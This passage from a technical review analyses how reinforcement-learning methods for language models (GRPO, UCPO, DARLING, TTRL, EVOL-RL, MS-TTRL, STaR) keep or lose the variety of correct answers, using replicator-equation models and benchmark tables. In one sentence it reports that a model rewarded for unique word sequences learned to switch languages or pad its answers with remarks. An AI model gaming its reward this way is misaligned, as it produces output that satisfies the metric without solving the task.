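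The paper proves convergence for the ordinary gradient, under which Rᵢ − pᵢS is how fast the parameter θᵢ changes, rather than the share pᵢ. The shares still converge to the same target, pᵢ* = Rᵢ/S, because −Σ pᵢ* ln pᵢ falls at the rate S Σ(pᵢ − pᵢ*)², which is zero only when every share is at its target.

The paper compares GRPO with IPS-GRPO by training a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid answers that a program can list in full. The model has to propose causal graphs that fit some observations, stacks of blocks that match a view from above, or logical formulas that fit a partial table. Its samples covered 16%, 32% and 10% of the valid answers on the three tasks after GRPO, and 44%, 90% and 61% after IPS-GRPO. The paper does not report how often a single attempt was valid, so it is unknown whether IPS-GRPO lowered pass@1.

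In a second experiment, a chemical language model searched for drug-like molecules that bind to a coronavirus protein and that chemists could synthesise. Within 10,000 evaluations, the standard method, REINVENT, found 5,695 distinct molecules scoring above 0.80, and adding the scaling raised this to 7,371. The wider search also found more of the best molecules, with 1,580 scoring above 0.85, compared with 418 for REINVENT alone.

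IPS-GRPO preserves variety only among outcomes that it counts separately. In a grid world with two equally rewarded destinations, 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. GRPO sent nearly every attempt to the first. IPS-GRPO kept both destinations in use, but the model still settled on a few of the paths to each. In the polygon problem, all three methods end in the answer 35. Without a program to tell the methods apart, IPS-GRPO would treat them as a single outcome and do nothing to keep all three in use.

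### Aiming for equal shares

Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), from Lochab and colleagues, makes equal shares part of the objective. It maximises

log Z − τ KL(u‖q)

where Z is the model's probability of answering correctly, q is its distribution over the correct answers, u is the uniform distribution over the same answers, and τ is the strength of the penalty. The KL term measures how far q is from uniform. Neither term can exceed zero, and both reach it only if the model never makes a mistake and uses all the correct answers equally often.

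The order of u and q inside the KL term matters because the push from KL(u‖q) on a correct answer does not fade as that answer becomes rare. Swapping them would give an entropy bonus restricted to correct answers, whose push does fade.

In training, the algorithm computes the model's probability for each of the n correct attempts in a group and rescales these probabilities to sum to one, which gives q̂ᵢ. It then multiplies the advantage of correct attempt i by

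(1 − τ) + τ n (1/q̂ᵢ) / Σ(1/q̂ⱼ)

This moves advantage from common answers to rare ones without changing the total. Failed attempts keep their usual negative advantage.

Lochab and colleagues used τ = 0.2, which is a mild correction. In the polygon group, with one fixed text per method, the corner attempt's advantage would rise from 0.77 to 0.88 and each pairs attempt's advantage would fall to 0.75. The pairs method would still pull ahead because it has four attempts in the group. If each answer had its own parameter, the pairs method's lead would on average grow 20% more slowly than under GRPO, but it would not shrink. The exact gradient of the objective would shrink the lead once the model's success rate passed 1 − τ, or 80%. The training rule loses this effect because it adjusts the advantages after GRPO has subtracted the group average, whereas IPS-GRPO adjusts the rewards before that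 step. In the paper's simulation with 20 outputs, UCPO kept the three correct outputs near equal shares, a better result than this calculation suggests.

A robustness theorem supports equal shares. Suppose some change disables up to s of the K correct answers, and nobody knows in advance which ones. In the worst case, it disables the s most probable answers, which together hold at least s/K of the probability. Equal shares limit the loss to exactly s/K, and no other division does as well. If the three polygon methods have shares of 57%, 29% and 14%, losing the first leaves 43%, while equal shares would leave 67% whichever method was lost. A designer who knows which methods are fragile could do better by favouring the others.

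On five mathematics benchmarks, UCPO raised pass@64 for all three models that Lochab and colleagues trained. Pass@1 barely changed for the two larger models and fell by two points for the smallest.

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
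| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

After GRPO, an average of 18.2% of the mathematical expressions in a correct solution appeared in none of the other correct solutions to the same problem, compared with 21.5% after UCPO.

### Why an entropy bonus is a poor substitute

An entropy bonus also rewards rare answers, whether or not they are correct. Lochab and colleagues state a theorem that a weak enough bonus leaves wrong answers with zero probability. The theorem cannot be right, because the formula from the bandit section, pᵢ ∝ exp(Rᵢ/e), gives every wrong answer a positive probability at any bonus strength. In their own simulation, wrong answers received more probability as the bonus grew stronger, which is consistent with the formula.

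The entropy bonus does the most harm on easy problems. When every attempt in a group passes, the bonus acts alone and pushes probability towards mistakes. In the language-model runs, it raised pass@64 by 0.2 to 2.1 points over GRPO, compared with 3.5 to 4.8 for UCPO. The share of unique expressions in correct solutions fell to 15.4%, below GRPO's, so most of the extra randomness evidently did not produce new ways of solving the problem.

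### What counts as the same answer

UCPO treats every distinct text as a separate answer. If the pairs method has 100 wordings and the corner method has 10, giving each text equal probability puts 91% on the pairs method. A change that disabled the pairs method would disable all 100 wordings and leave only the 9% on the corner method, compared with 50% if the two methods had equal probability. The robustness theorem therefore covers the loss of a method only if the algorithm treats all wordings of a method as one answer.

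Length makes this worse. If two correct solutions are each 500 tokens long, with average token probabilities of 0.90 and 0.89, the first is about 270 times as probable as the second. Taken literally, UCPO's formula gives almost the whole bonus in a group to the least probable solution, which will often be the longest. With five correct solutions and τ = 0.2, the formula multiplies that solution's advantage by about 1.8 and the others' by 0.8.

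*ReCo* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for length by weighting each attempt by the inverse of the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so the two solutions above get weights that differ by only 1%. This method doesn't require deciding which answers are equivalent, but its weights measure how unusual the wording is, and they apply to failed attempts as well.

ReCo's second change concerns individual tokens. GRPO multiplies a token's update by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, which is 1.06 for a token that has risen from 90% to 95%. ReCo uses the ratio of p(1 − p) instead, which is 0.53, so a nearly certain choice gets less reinforcement. Together the two changes raised average pass@64 from 65.8% to 68.9% on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 69.0% to 72.6% on a 7-billion-parameter one, while results at small k were similar to GRPO's. Late in training,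 the share of distinct openings among 16 attempts, judged by their first 300 characters, was also higher, at 95% with ReCo and 66% with GRPO. Since Zhou and Li found that RLVR acts mostly on openings, ReCo may help most there.

*Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to compare attempts by meaning. In its example, the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0, two solutions that use the quadratic formula share a strategy even if one shows more steps, while factoring into (x − 2)(x − 3) is a different strategy. A larger language model reads all eight attempts and groups them by their main idea. The algorithm then divides each attempt's advantage by the size of its group raised to a power α between 0 and 1.

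At α = 1 this rule is very close to fitness sharing. The four pairs attempts would get 0.19 each, which adds up to as much as the one corner attempt gets. But the rule also divides the penalty for a common mistake among the attempts that make it, so the three wrong attempts would together lose only as much as one does under GRPO. On the AIME, a seven-billion-parameter model's average pass@k over k from 1 to 64 was 0.131 before training, 0.116 after GRPO and 0.160 after training with the new weights.

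*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DARLING, which uses a trained classifier to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. DARLING multiplies each answer's reward by the proportion of the other attempts that differ from it. This multiplier can't exceed 1, so DARLING preserves fewer strategies than inverse scaling does. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, the two best strategies would earn 0.5 each if each produced half the attempts. The third could earn no more than 0.5 even at its rarest, so it would disappear.

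Li and colleagues also tested a bonus based on wording instead of meaning. They rewarded sequences of four words that appeared in no other attempt, and the model learned to switch languages or add remarks about how hard the problem was. For a four-billion-parameter model on four competition benchmarks, pass@1 was 23.4% with GRPO, 22.5% with the word bonus and 26.9% with DARLING. Pass@128 was 53.4% with GRPO, 54.5% with the word bonus and 61.0% with DARLING.

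*G2RPO* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) groups correct answers with a text-embedding model, which turns each answer into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. If a group's correct answers form K clusters, each answer in a cluster that holds a share y of the correct answers has λ(1/(Ky) − 1) added to its advantage. In the polygon group, with λ = 1.5, this raises the corner attempt's advantage from 0.77 to 3.02 and lowers each pairs attempt's to 0.21. In the paper's equations, a model that concentrates on one correct method also reduces its mistakes faster, so spreading out would slow learning. To compensate, a second term increases the penalty on each mistake, here from −1.29 to −1.72.

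A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way produced an average of 10.3 clusters of correct answers per problem, compared with 3.4 before training and 1.5 after GRPO. These clusters are unlikely to represent ten different methods, because training rewarded the same clusters that the researchers then counted, and the embedding model by default reads only the first 256 word pieces of a text. The gain in accuracy is better evidence, because the bonus did not reward it directly. Pass@1 on the 2024 AIME was 53.8%, compared with 45.9% after GRPO.

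| Method | Two answers are the same if | Change in pass@1 from GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| IPS-GRPO | they reach the same outcome | not reported |
| UCPO | their texts are identical | −2.0 to +0.2 points |
| ReCo | no grouping; uses average token probability | about zero |
| Hu and colleagues | a larger model finds the same main idea | about zero |
| DARLING | a classifier finds the same meaning | +1.9 and +3.5 points |
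| G2RPO | their embeddings are close | +1.4 to +7.9 points |

Variety among correct answers therefore need not reduce accuracy on single attempts. Li and colleagues credit the gains to better exploration during training. DARLING also shrinks the updates from problems where nearly every attempt uses the same method, much as F-GRPO does for easy problems, so some of its gain may come from training more on hard problems. Comparing meanings takes extra computation. Hu and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter judge for their 7-billion-parameter model.

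### Small groups and false passes

A strategy's measured frequency in a group of G attempts is either zero or at least 1/G. The algorithm therefore gives nothing to a strategy that is missing from the group, and scales up the reward of one that appears by at most a factor of G. A rare strategy can spread only if G times its unscaled reward exceeds the average scaled reward of the strategies already in use. With three reliable strategies at equal shares and groups of eight, that average is about 2.9, so a new strategy needs an unscaled reward of at least 0.36.

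The group-size experiments with IPS-GRPO partly fit this picture. On the causal-graph puzzles with a very low minimum frequency (ε = 0.01), the model found 18% of the valid answers with groups of four, 28% with eight and 41% with 16, but only 32% with 32 and 37% with 64. The paper attributes this to the very large rewards that rare outcomes can earn in big groups. Setting ε to 0.2 caps the scaled reward at five times the original, which raised the result for groups of eight to 42% but lowered it for groups of 32 to 26%. The experiments therefore give no simple rule for choosing ε. Another drawback of the cap is that outcomes rarer than 20% all get the same scaled reward, so nothing evens out their frequencies.

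Large rewards for rare answers are most dangerous when the checker makes errors. Suppose three correct methods always pass, and 30 wrong methods each pass 10% of the time. J is then 0.9, and ordinary selection removes the wrong methods. But dividing each reward by the exact probability of the method used makes each method's share of attempts proportional to its pass rate. The correct methods contribute 3 to the sum and the wrong ones contribute 30 × 0.1, which is also 3, so half of all attempts end up wrong.

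Small groups happen to protect against this. In a group of eight, a rare mistake gets an average reward of at most 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, well below the 2.9 for correct methods, so it dies out. In a group of 64, its average reward could reach 6.4, and it would spread. Setting ε to 0.2 would remove it at any group size. Both limits also remove correct methods that the checker usually rejects, because their pass rates are as low as a mistake's.

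The other methods differ in how much they can over-reward a false pass. Hu and colleagues' method never raises an advantage above its GRPO value, and DARLING never gives more than the full reward. In groups of eight, UCPO can multiply an advantage by at most 2.2. ReCo caps its weights at 10. G2RPO can over-reward a false pass the most, unless the designer clips its bonus. If 15 of 16 attempts pass and one of the 15 is a false pass in a cluster of its own, a constant λ of 1.5 gives it an advantage of about 10, compared with 0.26 under GRPO.

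Rad and colleagues include checker errors in their equations, but their experiments assume a perfect checker. *Rate or Fate?* includes runs in which the checker's verdicts are randomly flipped. Repeating those runs with each of these bonuses would show how much checker error the bonuses can tolerate. All of the bonuses need a checker, so they don't apply to a model that has none and grades its answers by majority vote.

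## Training on the majority vote

Without a checker, a model can still grade its answers by comparing them with one another. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model on the problems it has to solve without showing it their solutions. For each problem, the model writes 64 attempts, and the most frequent final answer becomes the label. Training uses 32 of these attempts. Those that match the label get a reward of 1, the others get 0, and GRPO updates the model using these rewards.

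Training on the majority vote raised the pass@1 of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on the 2024 AIME from 12.9% to 40.2%. The model's average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by 1.4 points.

In RLVR, common methods gained an advantage as a side effect of how the model samples and updates. TTRL directly rewards the most common final answer, even when that answer is wrong.

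### Mostly right rewards from mostly wrong labels

At the start of the AIME run, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to a "Lucky Hit", in which a wrong attempt correctly gets 0 because it differs from an incorrect majority answer. For example, if the true answer is 204 and the majority answer is 96, an attempt that answers 310 gets 0. The untrained model's mistakes varied so widely that its most common answer made up only 16.6% of attempts on average. Most wrong attempts therefore differed from the majority answer even when that answer was wrong.

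The 92% is less reassuring than it looks because, when the vote is wrong, every correct attempt gets 0 and only wrong attempts get 1. As a checker, the vote then has a true-positive rate of zero and a false-positive rate above zero, so J is negative, and training on that problem alone would remove the correct answer.

Accuracy can still rise because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. Learning from problems where the majority vote is right can improve its answers to problems where the vote is wrong, and training takes new votes as the model improves. On a set of AMC competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial majority vote. If training had only made the initial majority answer to each problem more likely, accuracy could not have risen above that of the initial vote.

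Some of the gain may come from shorter answers. When Zuo and colleagues trained the same model on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, its average answer shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, so it probably hit the 3,072-token limit less often. Accuracy rose by 45 points on that level and by 17 on the hardest, where the model had less knowledge to build on.

### When fitness equals share

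In a simple version, the reward for an answer is the probability that another attempt agrees with it. An answer's fitness is then its share, fᵢ = pᵢ, and the average fitness is Σ pⱼ².

Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular mistake 40% of the time, and spreads the remaining 30% evenly over thirty other answers. The average fitness is 0.253, so the correct answer and the common mistake both gain at first. The correct answer peaks at about 31%. Then the average fitness rises above its own, and its share falls below 1% after about 8 units of time.

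TTRL rewards only the attempts that match the most common answer. With these shares, the mistake wins a vote among 64 attempts about 83% of the time, and it would win more often with more attempts. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that the vote discards all information about the other answers, which may include the correct one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the field has lacked a formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable.

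Jaeho Hwang and Uiwon Hwang, in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, worked out how much exploration it takes to stop the leader. They add a term to the training loss that pulls the model towards equal probabilities for all n possible answers, with strength c. Under the natural gradient, the shares follow

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(pᵢ − Σ pⱼ²) + c(1/n − pᵢ)

This is Hofbauer's selection-mutation equation for a coordination game in which mutation produces every answer at the same rate, so the shares always settle down. Hwang and Hwang prove that the ordinary gradient has the same resting points with the same stability, unlike in the case of equally good bandit arms, where the two gradients differed.

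If one answer has share M and the others are equal, the equation reduces to

dM/dt = (M − 1/n) × (n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M) − c)

The leader gains when the second bracket is positive. Near an even spread, M is close to 1/n and the bracket is close to 1/n − c, so the even spread is stable only if c exceeds 1/n. The product M(1 − M) is largest at M = 1/2, where the bracket is zero if c = n/(4(n − 1)). If c is above that value, no collapsed state can persist.

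For ten answers, the two thresholds are 0.10 and 0.278. When c is between them, the outcome depends on the leader's starting probability, M. If M is less than half, the leader is held back only if c exceeds n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M), which is 0.14 for a leader at 15% and 0.23 for one at 30%. The table gives the leader's final share.

| Smoothing c | Leader starts at 15% | Leader starts at 30% | Leader starts at 90% |
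|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 0.15 | 10% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| 0.30 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Collapse is easier to prevent early because a small leader has only a small advantage from being common. Reversing a collapse takes a larger c. A leader at 90% starts to shrink once c exceeds 0.10, but selection favors it more strongly as its share falls toward one half, so it stops shrinking partway unless c is at least 0.278.

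The gap between the threshold for preventing collapse and the threshold for reversing it widens with the number of possible answers. With 1,000 answers, collapse is prevented above 0.001 but reversed only above 0.250. An entropy bonus has a similar gap. At any positive strength, it brought equally good bandit arms to equal shares, but with the majority-vote reward and 16 answers, the even spread is stable only above 0.0625, and collapsed states persist up to 0.193.

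TTRL's actual vote needs much stronger smoothing. For ten answers and groups of 16, Hwang and Hwang computed thresholds of 0.363 and 0.766. With groups of 64, the thresholds rise to 0.623 and 1.290 because a larger vote exaggerates a small lead more. The lowest threshold is more than 300 times TTRL's KL penalty coefficient of 0.001. In their analysis, raising the sampling temperature changes only how fast the model collapses. In simulations at temperatures from 0.6 to 2, 62 of 64 runs ended on the same answer.

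Smoothing also has a serious drawback. The state it preserves gives every answer the same probability, so a model with ten options would be right 10% of the time.

### Where the bonus enters the update

A bonus for rare answers can keep some variety without making all answers equally likely. Hwang and Hwang give each attempt a bonus of −ln(share of the group with the same answer), multiplied by a coefficient. Whether the bonus prevents collapse depends on whether the algorithm adds it before or after GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

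For example, in a nearly collapsed group of eight, seven attempts might agree and one differ. With a coefficient of 0.6, adding the bonus to the rewards before the division gives the seven attempts 1 + 0.6 × ln(8/7) = 1.08 each and the odd one 0.6 × ln 8 = 1.25. The odd answer now has the highest reward, and its advantage after normalisation is +2.65.

If GRPO normalises the vote's rewards before adding the bonus, the odd attempt starts with an advantage of −2.65. Its bonus, minus the group's average bonus, adds only 1.02, which leaves −1.62. The same bonus with the same coefficient is now too small to offset the vote's penalty, because normalising triples the gap in rewards but leaves the bonus unchanged.

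If the bonus is added before normalisation, the rare answer wins when the coefficient exceeds 1/ln(G − 1), where G is the group size. This threshold is the same for models that still have variety and models that have lost it. Adding the bonus after normalisation gives each kind of model its own threshold, as can be seen in the values for free-form answers.

| | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
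| Bonus before normalisation | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Bonus after, to prevent collapse | 1.38 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Bonus after, to reverse collapse | 1.55 | 1.53 | 1.67 | 1.95 |

Preventing collapse takes a coefficient two to three times as large if the bonus is added after the division rather than before it. Reversing collapse takes a coefficient three times as large in groups of eight and eight times as large in groups of 64, because the standard deviation of a nearly unanimous group shrinks as the group grows.

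These calculations assume one problem with one leading answer, where the other answers all have equal shares. Real models train on many problems at once with shared parameters, so the thresholds needed testing.

### Three tests of the thresholds

Hwang and Hwang began with a small network that chooses among 256 ordered actions, as some robot-control models do. When they included smoothing in the loss, the smoothing coefficient needed to prevent collapse hardly changed as they varied the learning rate by up to tenfold. When they applied smoothing as a separate step, the coefficient had to rise in proportion to the learning rate.

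They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to answer 64 ten-option questions with a single letter, rewarding agreement within groups of 16. For this group size, the predicted smoothing thresholds are 0.0875 for collapse and 0.243 for recovery. When they slowly lowered the smoothing on a model with evenly spread answers, it collapsed between 0.103 and 0.119. When they slowly raised the smoothing on a collapsed model, it recovered between 0.240 and 0.243 in all four runs. Recovery therefore required about twice as much smoothing as avoiding collapse.

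In the majority-vote version of this experiment, the model collapsed to preferring the same letter for every question, and its accuracy was 12%, close to chance.

The last test was closest to ordinary TTRL. Hwang and Hwang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model for 200 steps, with groups of eight, on 128 MATH-500 problems chosen so that about half of the initial majority answers were wrong. In the table, a problem counts as collapsed if one answer makes up at least 95% of the samples, excluding problems that had little variety to begin with. For the best-of-32 score, a separate model that grades reasoning steps chose among 32 answers.

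| Training | Collapsed problems | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 35.4% | 81.6% | 60.3% |
| TTRL | 72.5% | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| TTRL, bonus of 0.6 before normalisation | 0.6% | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |
| TTRL, bonus of 0.6 after normalisation | 71.7% | 48.7% | 57.2% | 52.8% |

Whether the bonus was applied before or after normalisation determined the outcome in every run. Hwang and Hwang varied the coefficient and found the threshold between 0.45 and 0.6 for a bonus applied before normalisation, and between 1.2 and 1.8 for one applied after it. These ranges contain the predicted values of 0.51 and 1.38.

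The well-placed bonus raised pass@32 by 15 points and lowered pass@1 by 12 compared with plain TTRL. The bonus rewards rare answers whether they are right or wrong, so it removes most of the benefit of following the vote. A coefficient of 0.8 lowered pass@1 further, to 24%, in the two runs that kept producing readable answers. A third run stopped giving answers in the required format.

On these problems, TTRL mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would already have reached by majority vote. The untrained model's majority answer was right 53.7% of the time, more often than a single answer from the trained model. A user who could sample 32 answers per problem would have done better to skip training and take the majority vote. However, the problems were deliberately hard for majority voting, so these figures don't contradict the larger gains that Zuo and colleagues found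 on full benchmarks.

### Why equal treatment cannot correct the majority

Smoothing, the entropy bonus and the rare-answer bonus depend only on how common an answer is, not on its content. Hwang and Hwang prove that, for a single problem and without sampling noise, this kind of exploration can never change the order of the answers.

To overtake a mistake, the correct answer would first have to become equally probable. Both probabilities would then change at the same rate, so they would stay equal. Because only one solution of the equation passes through any point, they would also have been equal at every earlier time. An answer that starts out less probable than another therefore stays less probable, however strong the exploration is.

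Noise and shared parameters can break this rule in practice, but they help little. In the MATH-500 runs, the share of wrong majorities that became right rose from 9.9% to 14.7% with the bonus, and the share of right majorities that became wrong rose from 14.7% to 16.6%. Neither difference is statistically clear. The bonus does reliably keep the correct answer among the samples, where something other than the majority vote may pick it out.

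To correct the vote, the loop needs a signal that depends on an answer's content. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools such as code execution to check answers and gives verified ones more weight, so a verified answer can outweigh a more popular one. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the leading answer only when the consensus is strong, and uses weak answers as negative examples. This avoids amplifying a noisy vote, but it would not stop a mistake that most attempts share.

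### Majority for selection, novelty for variation

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, keep the majority vote but also reward novel reasoning. Their method, EVOL-RL, gives attempts with the majority answer a reward between 0.5 and 1 and other valid attempts a reward between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, more novel attempts get higher rewards. An embedding model compares the reasoning texts, and an attempt counts as more novel if it differs from the typical attempt with the same verdict (majority or not) and has no near-duplicate in the whole group.

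Under EVOL-RL, an unusual route to the majority answer can earn twice as much as the most typical one, but no attempt with a minority answer can earn more than one with the majority answer. If majority and minority rewards each average the middle of their range, even the most novel minority attempt falls below the group average once more than a sixth of the group gives the majority answer. EVOL-RL therefore protects different ways of reaching the popular answer much more than it protects unpopular answers. To help preserve unpopular answers, it adds an entropy bonus on individual tokens and loosens clipping for attempts that training makes more likely.

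Zhou and colleagues used TTRL to train a four-billion-parameter model on the 2024 AIME problems without their answers. The model's pass@16 fell from 32.4% before training to 16.7% after, the same as its pass@1. The trained model solved the same five of the 30 problems on every attempt and never solved the other 25.

| Training | Pass@1, AIME 2024 | Pass@16, AIME 2024 | Pass@1, AIME 2025 | Pass@16, AIME 2025 |
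|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 32.4% | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| TTRL | 16.7% | 16.7% | 4.6% | 18.5% |
| EVOL-RL | 20.6% | 40.9% | 17.1% | 42.0% |

The model was not trained on the 2025 problems, so EVOL-RL improved more than its consistency on familiar questions. Across two model sizes, three training sets and five benchmarks, EVOL-RL beat TTRL by an average of 5.3 points in pass@1 and 11.8 points in pass@16. Variety lowered single-answer accuracy with the rare-answer bonus, but not with EVOL-RL.

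It is less clear how much of this comes from the novelty reward. When Zhou and colleagues removed it from training on MATH-500, pass@16 on the 2024 AIME fell from 43.2% to 27.0%. In training on the 2024 AIME problems, removing it lowered performance by only 5 points, while removing the entropy bonus lowered it by 10, roughly to where the model had started. Their theorem that novelty keeps every correct method in use assumes that the loop grades attempts correctly, which a majority vote cannot guarantee.

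### Problems with many right answers

A vote causes a different kind of damage when a problem has several correct answers, because it labels all but one of them wrong. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call the underlying difficulty the Frequency Conflict in *MS-TTRL*. A loop without a checker treats common answers as more likely to be correct, but a loop meant to produce varied answers has to reward rare ones more. A rare answer may be a valid alternative or a mistake, and its frequency does not show which.

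The experiments used the three HypoSpace tasks on which IPS-GRPO had kept more valid answers than GRPO did with a checker. On the block-stacking task, TTRL brought a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 99.9% accuracy, but it found only 9% of the valid answers. On the causal-graph task, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 19% when the two most common answers counted as correct instead of only the most common one, and to 1% when the top three did.

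MS-TTRL separates the two uses of frequency. To estimate whether an answer is correct, the model checks each distinct answer eight times by working backwards from it to the conditions of the problem. An answer that passes at least seven checks counts as correct, and one that passes four or fewer counts as wrong. The rest remain candidates. Each candidate's reward is its pass rate, and the model checks it again the next time the problem comes up.

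Only answers in the correct set get a bonus for rarity. If such an answer appears n times in a group of G, its reward is

0.9 + 0.1 × G/n

In a group of 16 attempts, an accepted answer that appears eight times receives a reward of 1.1 per attempt, and one that appears once receives 2.5. A candidate that passed six of eight checks receives 0.75, no matter how rare it is.

With an eight-billion-parameter model, this method performed almost as well as IPS-GRPO, which had access to the correct answers. The table shows the share of valid answers that each method recovered.

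| Task | TTRL | MS-TTRL | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 36.9% | 61.7% | 65.2% |
| Block stacks | 9.1% | 57.1% | 54.5% |
| Logical formulas | 26.0% | 48.0% | 46.5% |

The gain over the better of two vote-based methods averaged 19 points across three models on these tasks and one model on a fourth task. Training took only about 23% longer than with TTRL because MS-TTRL stores and reuses its verdicts.

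Restricting the bonus to accepted answers was essential for accuracy. On the causal-graph task with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, rewarding rarity without this restriction raised recovery of valid answers from 46% to 49% but cut accuracy from 94% to 60%. With the restriction, the model recovered 46% of the valid answers, compared with 37% after TTRL, but was about 6 points less accurate.

In the fourth task, the model must find numbers with a given property, such as primes within an interval. MS-TTRL recovered 44% of the valid answers, compared with 34% for TTRL, but the untrained model recovered more than either. Zhang and colleagues also use the same model to write and check the answers. A mistake that passes seven of the eight checks enters the correct set permanently, and the rarity bonus then helps make it more common.

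## Self-training and self-refinement

The training loops discussed so far change the model a little after each batch of attempts. Self-training is older and simpler, and it works in rounds. In each round, the model writes solutions to a set of problems, a filter keeps the good ones, and developers fine-tune the model on those. The best-known version is STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022. Its filter keeps the solutions that reach the correct final answer.

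In self-refinement, a model writes one answer, criticises it, rewrites it to meet the criticism, and repeats the process, all without changing its parameters. This changes a single draft, unlike self-training, which changes how often a model uses each method. Aman Madaan and colleagues introduced a widely used version, Self-Refine, in 2023.

### Filtering as selection

Suppose a model uses methods A and B equally often, and 60% of attempts with A pass the filter, compared with 50% of attempts with B. The filter then keeps six solutions by A for every five by B. If the fine-tuned model reproduces its training data exactly, the odds in favor of A have grown by a factor of 1.2. In general, a share changes from p to

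p × pass rate / average pass rate

This is the replicator equation for discrete generations, where the number of copies is strictly proportional to score. The odds are about 6 to 1 after 10 rounds and 95 to 1 after 25.

The calculation assumes that both methods keep failing at the same rate. But fine-tuning on correct solutions also teaches a model to make fewer mistakes. In the extreme case, the loop returns to the same problems and the model repeats only solutions that passed. Both methods then pass every time from the second round on, and the odds stay at 6 to 5. A loop that brings in new problems each round is closer to the first calculation.

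When methods are equally reliable, their ratio stays the same on average but can drift by chance in any single run. Exact refitting on M solutions is Wright's model with a population of M, so expected variety falls by a fraction 1/M per round. Nine rounds remove about a quarter of the variety if 32 solutions to a problem pass the filter each round, and about 92% if only four pass. Hard problems should therefore lose methods to chance soonest, although sharing parameters between problems weakens drift, as it does under GRPO.

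### Does the most common solution always win?

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar reach a harsher conclusion about STaR. In their analysis, the correct solution that starts out most probable takes over even without sampling noise. The log-ratio of two correct solutions changes at the rate

(p_A − p_B)/ρ

where ρ is the total probability of a correct answer. Take the earlier example in which A has 50%, B has 30% and mistakes have 20%. Exact refitting removes the mistakes in one round and leaves A and B at 62.5% and 37.5% for good. Under the equation for STaR, A's lead keeps growing after the mistakes are gone. Starting from 62.5%, A reaches 99% in about six units of time.

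The disagreement comes from how each analysis defines fitness. Under exact refitting, all correct solutions have the same fitness. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar instead set a correct solution's fitness equal to its share of the correct solutions, which is positive frequency dependence.

Actual fine-tuning takes gradient steps and rarely fits the data exactly. If each solution had its own parameter, a small step on a kept solution would raise that solution's parameter and also lower all the parameters, each in proportion to its solution's current probability. The log-ratio would then grow at an average rate of (p_A − p_B)(1/ρ − 1), which is 0.05 per unit of time in the example, compared with 0.25 in their equation. As with the two good bandit arms, the common solution's advantage shrinks to zero as the mistakes disappear.

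In the paper's simulations, a rule that took one step on one correct solution at a time followed nearly the same path as the paper's equation. This rule is very noisy, so random drift may explain some of the match. Winner-takes-all is therefore a plausible outcome for STaR, but filtering and refitting don't by themselves make it inevitable.

### Curated outputs and fresh data

Internet users run a similar loop unintentionally. Midjourney, an image generator, shows four images for a prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. The chosen images go into public datasets, and developers may train later models on them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each model trains only on images that users chose from the previous model's output.

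If a user picks among K images with probabilities proportional to exp(r), where r measures how much people like an image, then for very large K each image's share is multiplied by exp(r) and divided by the average of exp(r). This is the replicator equation. Selection is weaker when K is smaller. For example, if half the images are in a style that users are twice as likely to pick, one round raises that style's share to 67% when K is very large, but only to 63% when K is 4.

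Their main theorem is that the loop converges only to the images with the highest r that the first model could produce, and that these images keep their original frequencies relative to each other. The theorem assumes a perfect fit and unlimited samples, so it matches the result for exact refitting and doesn't account for drift.

The outcome changes when every round also includes real data. If a fraction m of the training data is real, the new shares are

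m × (shares in the real data) + (1 − m) × (shares after curation)

The first term acts as mutation. Suppose methods A and B keep their pass rates of 60% and 50%, and the real data contains equal numbers of each. With 10% real data, A's share settles at 77% and the average pass rate is 57.7%, compared with 60% if A took over. With 1% real data, A's share settles at 97%. Real data also sets a minimum share for each method, so with 10% real data, B's share could never stay below 5%, however low its pass rate.

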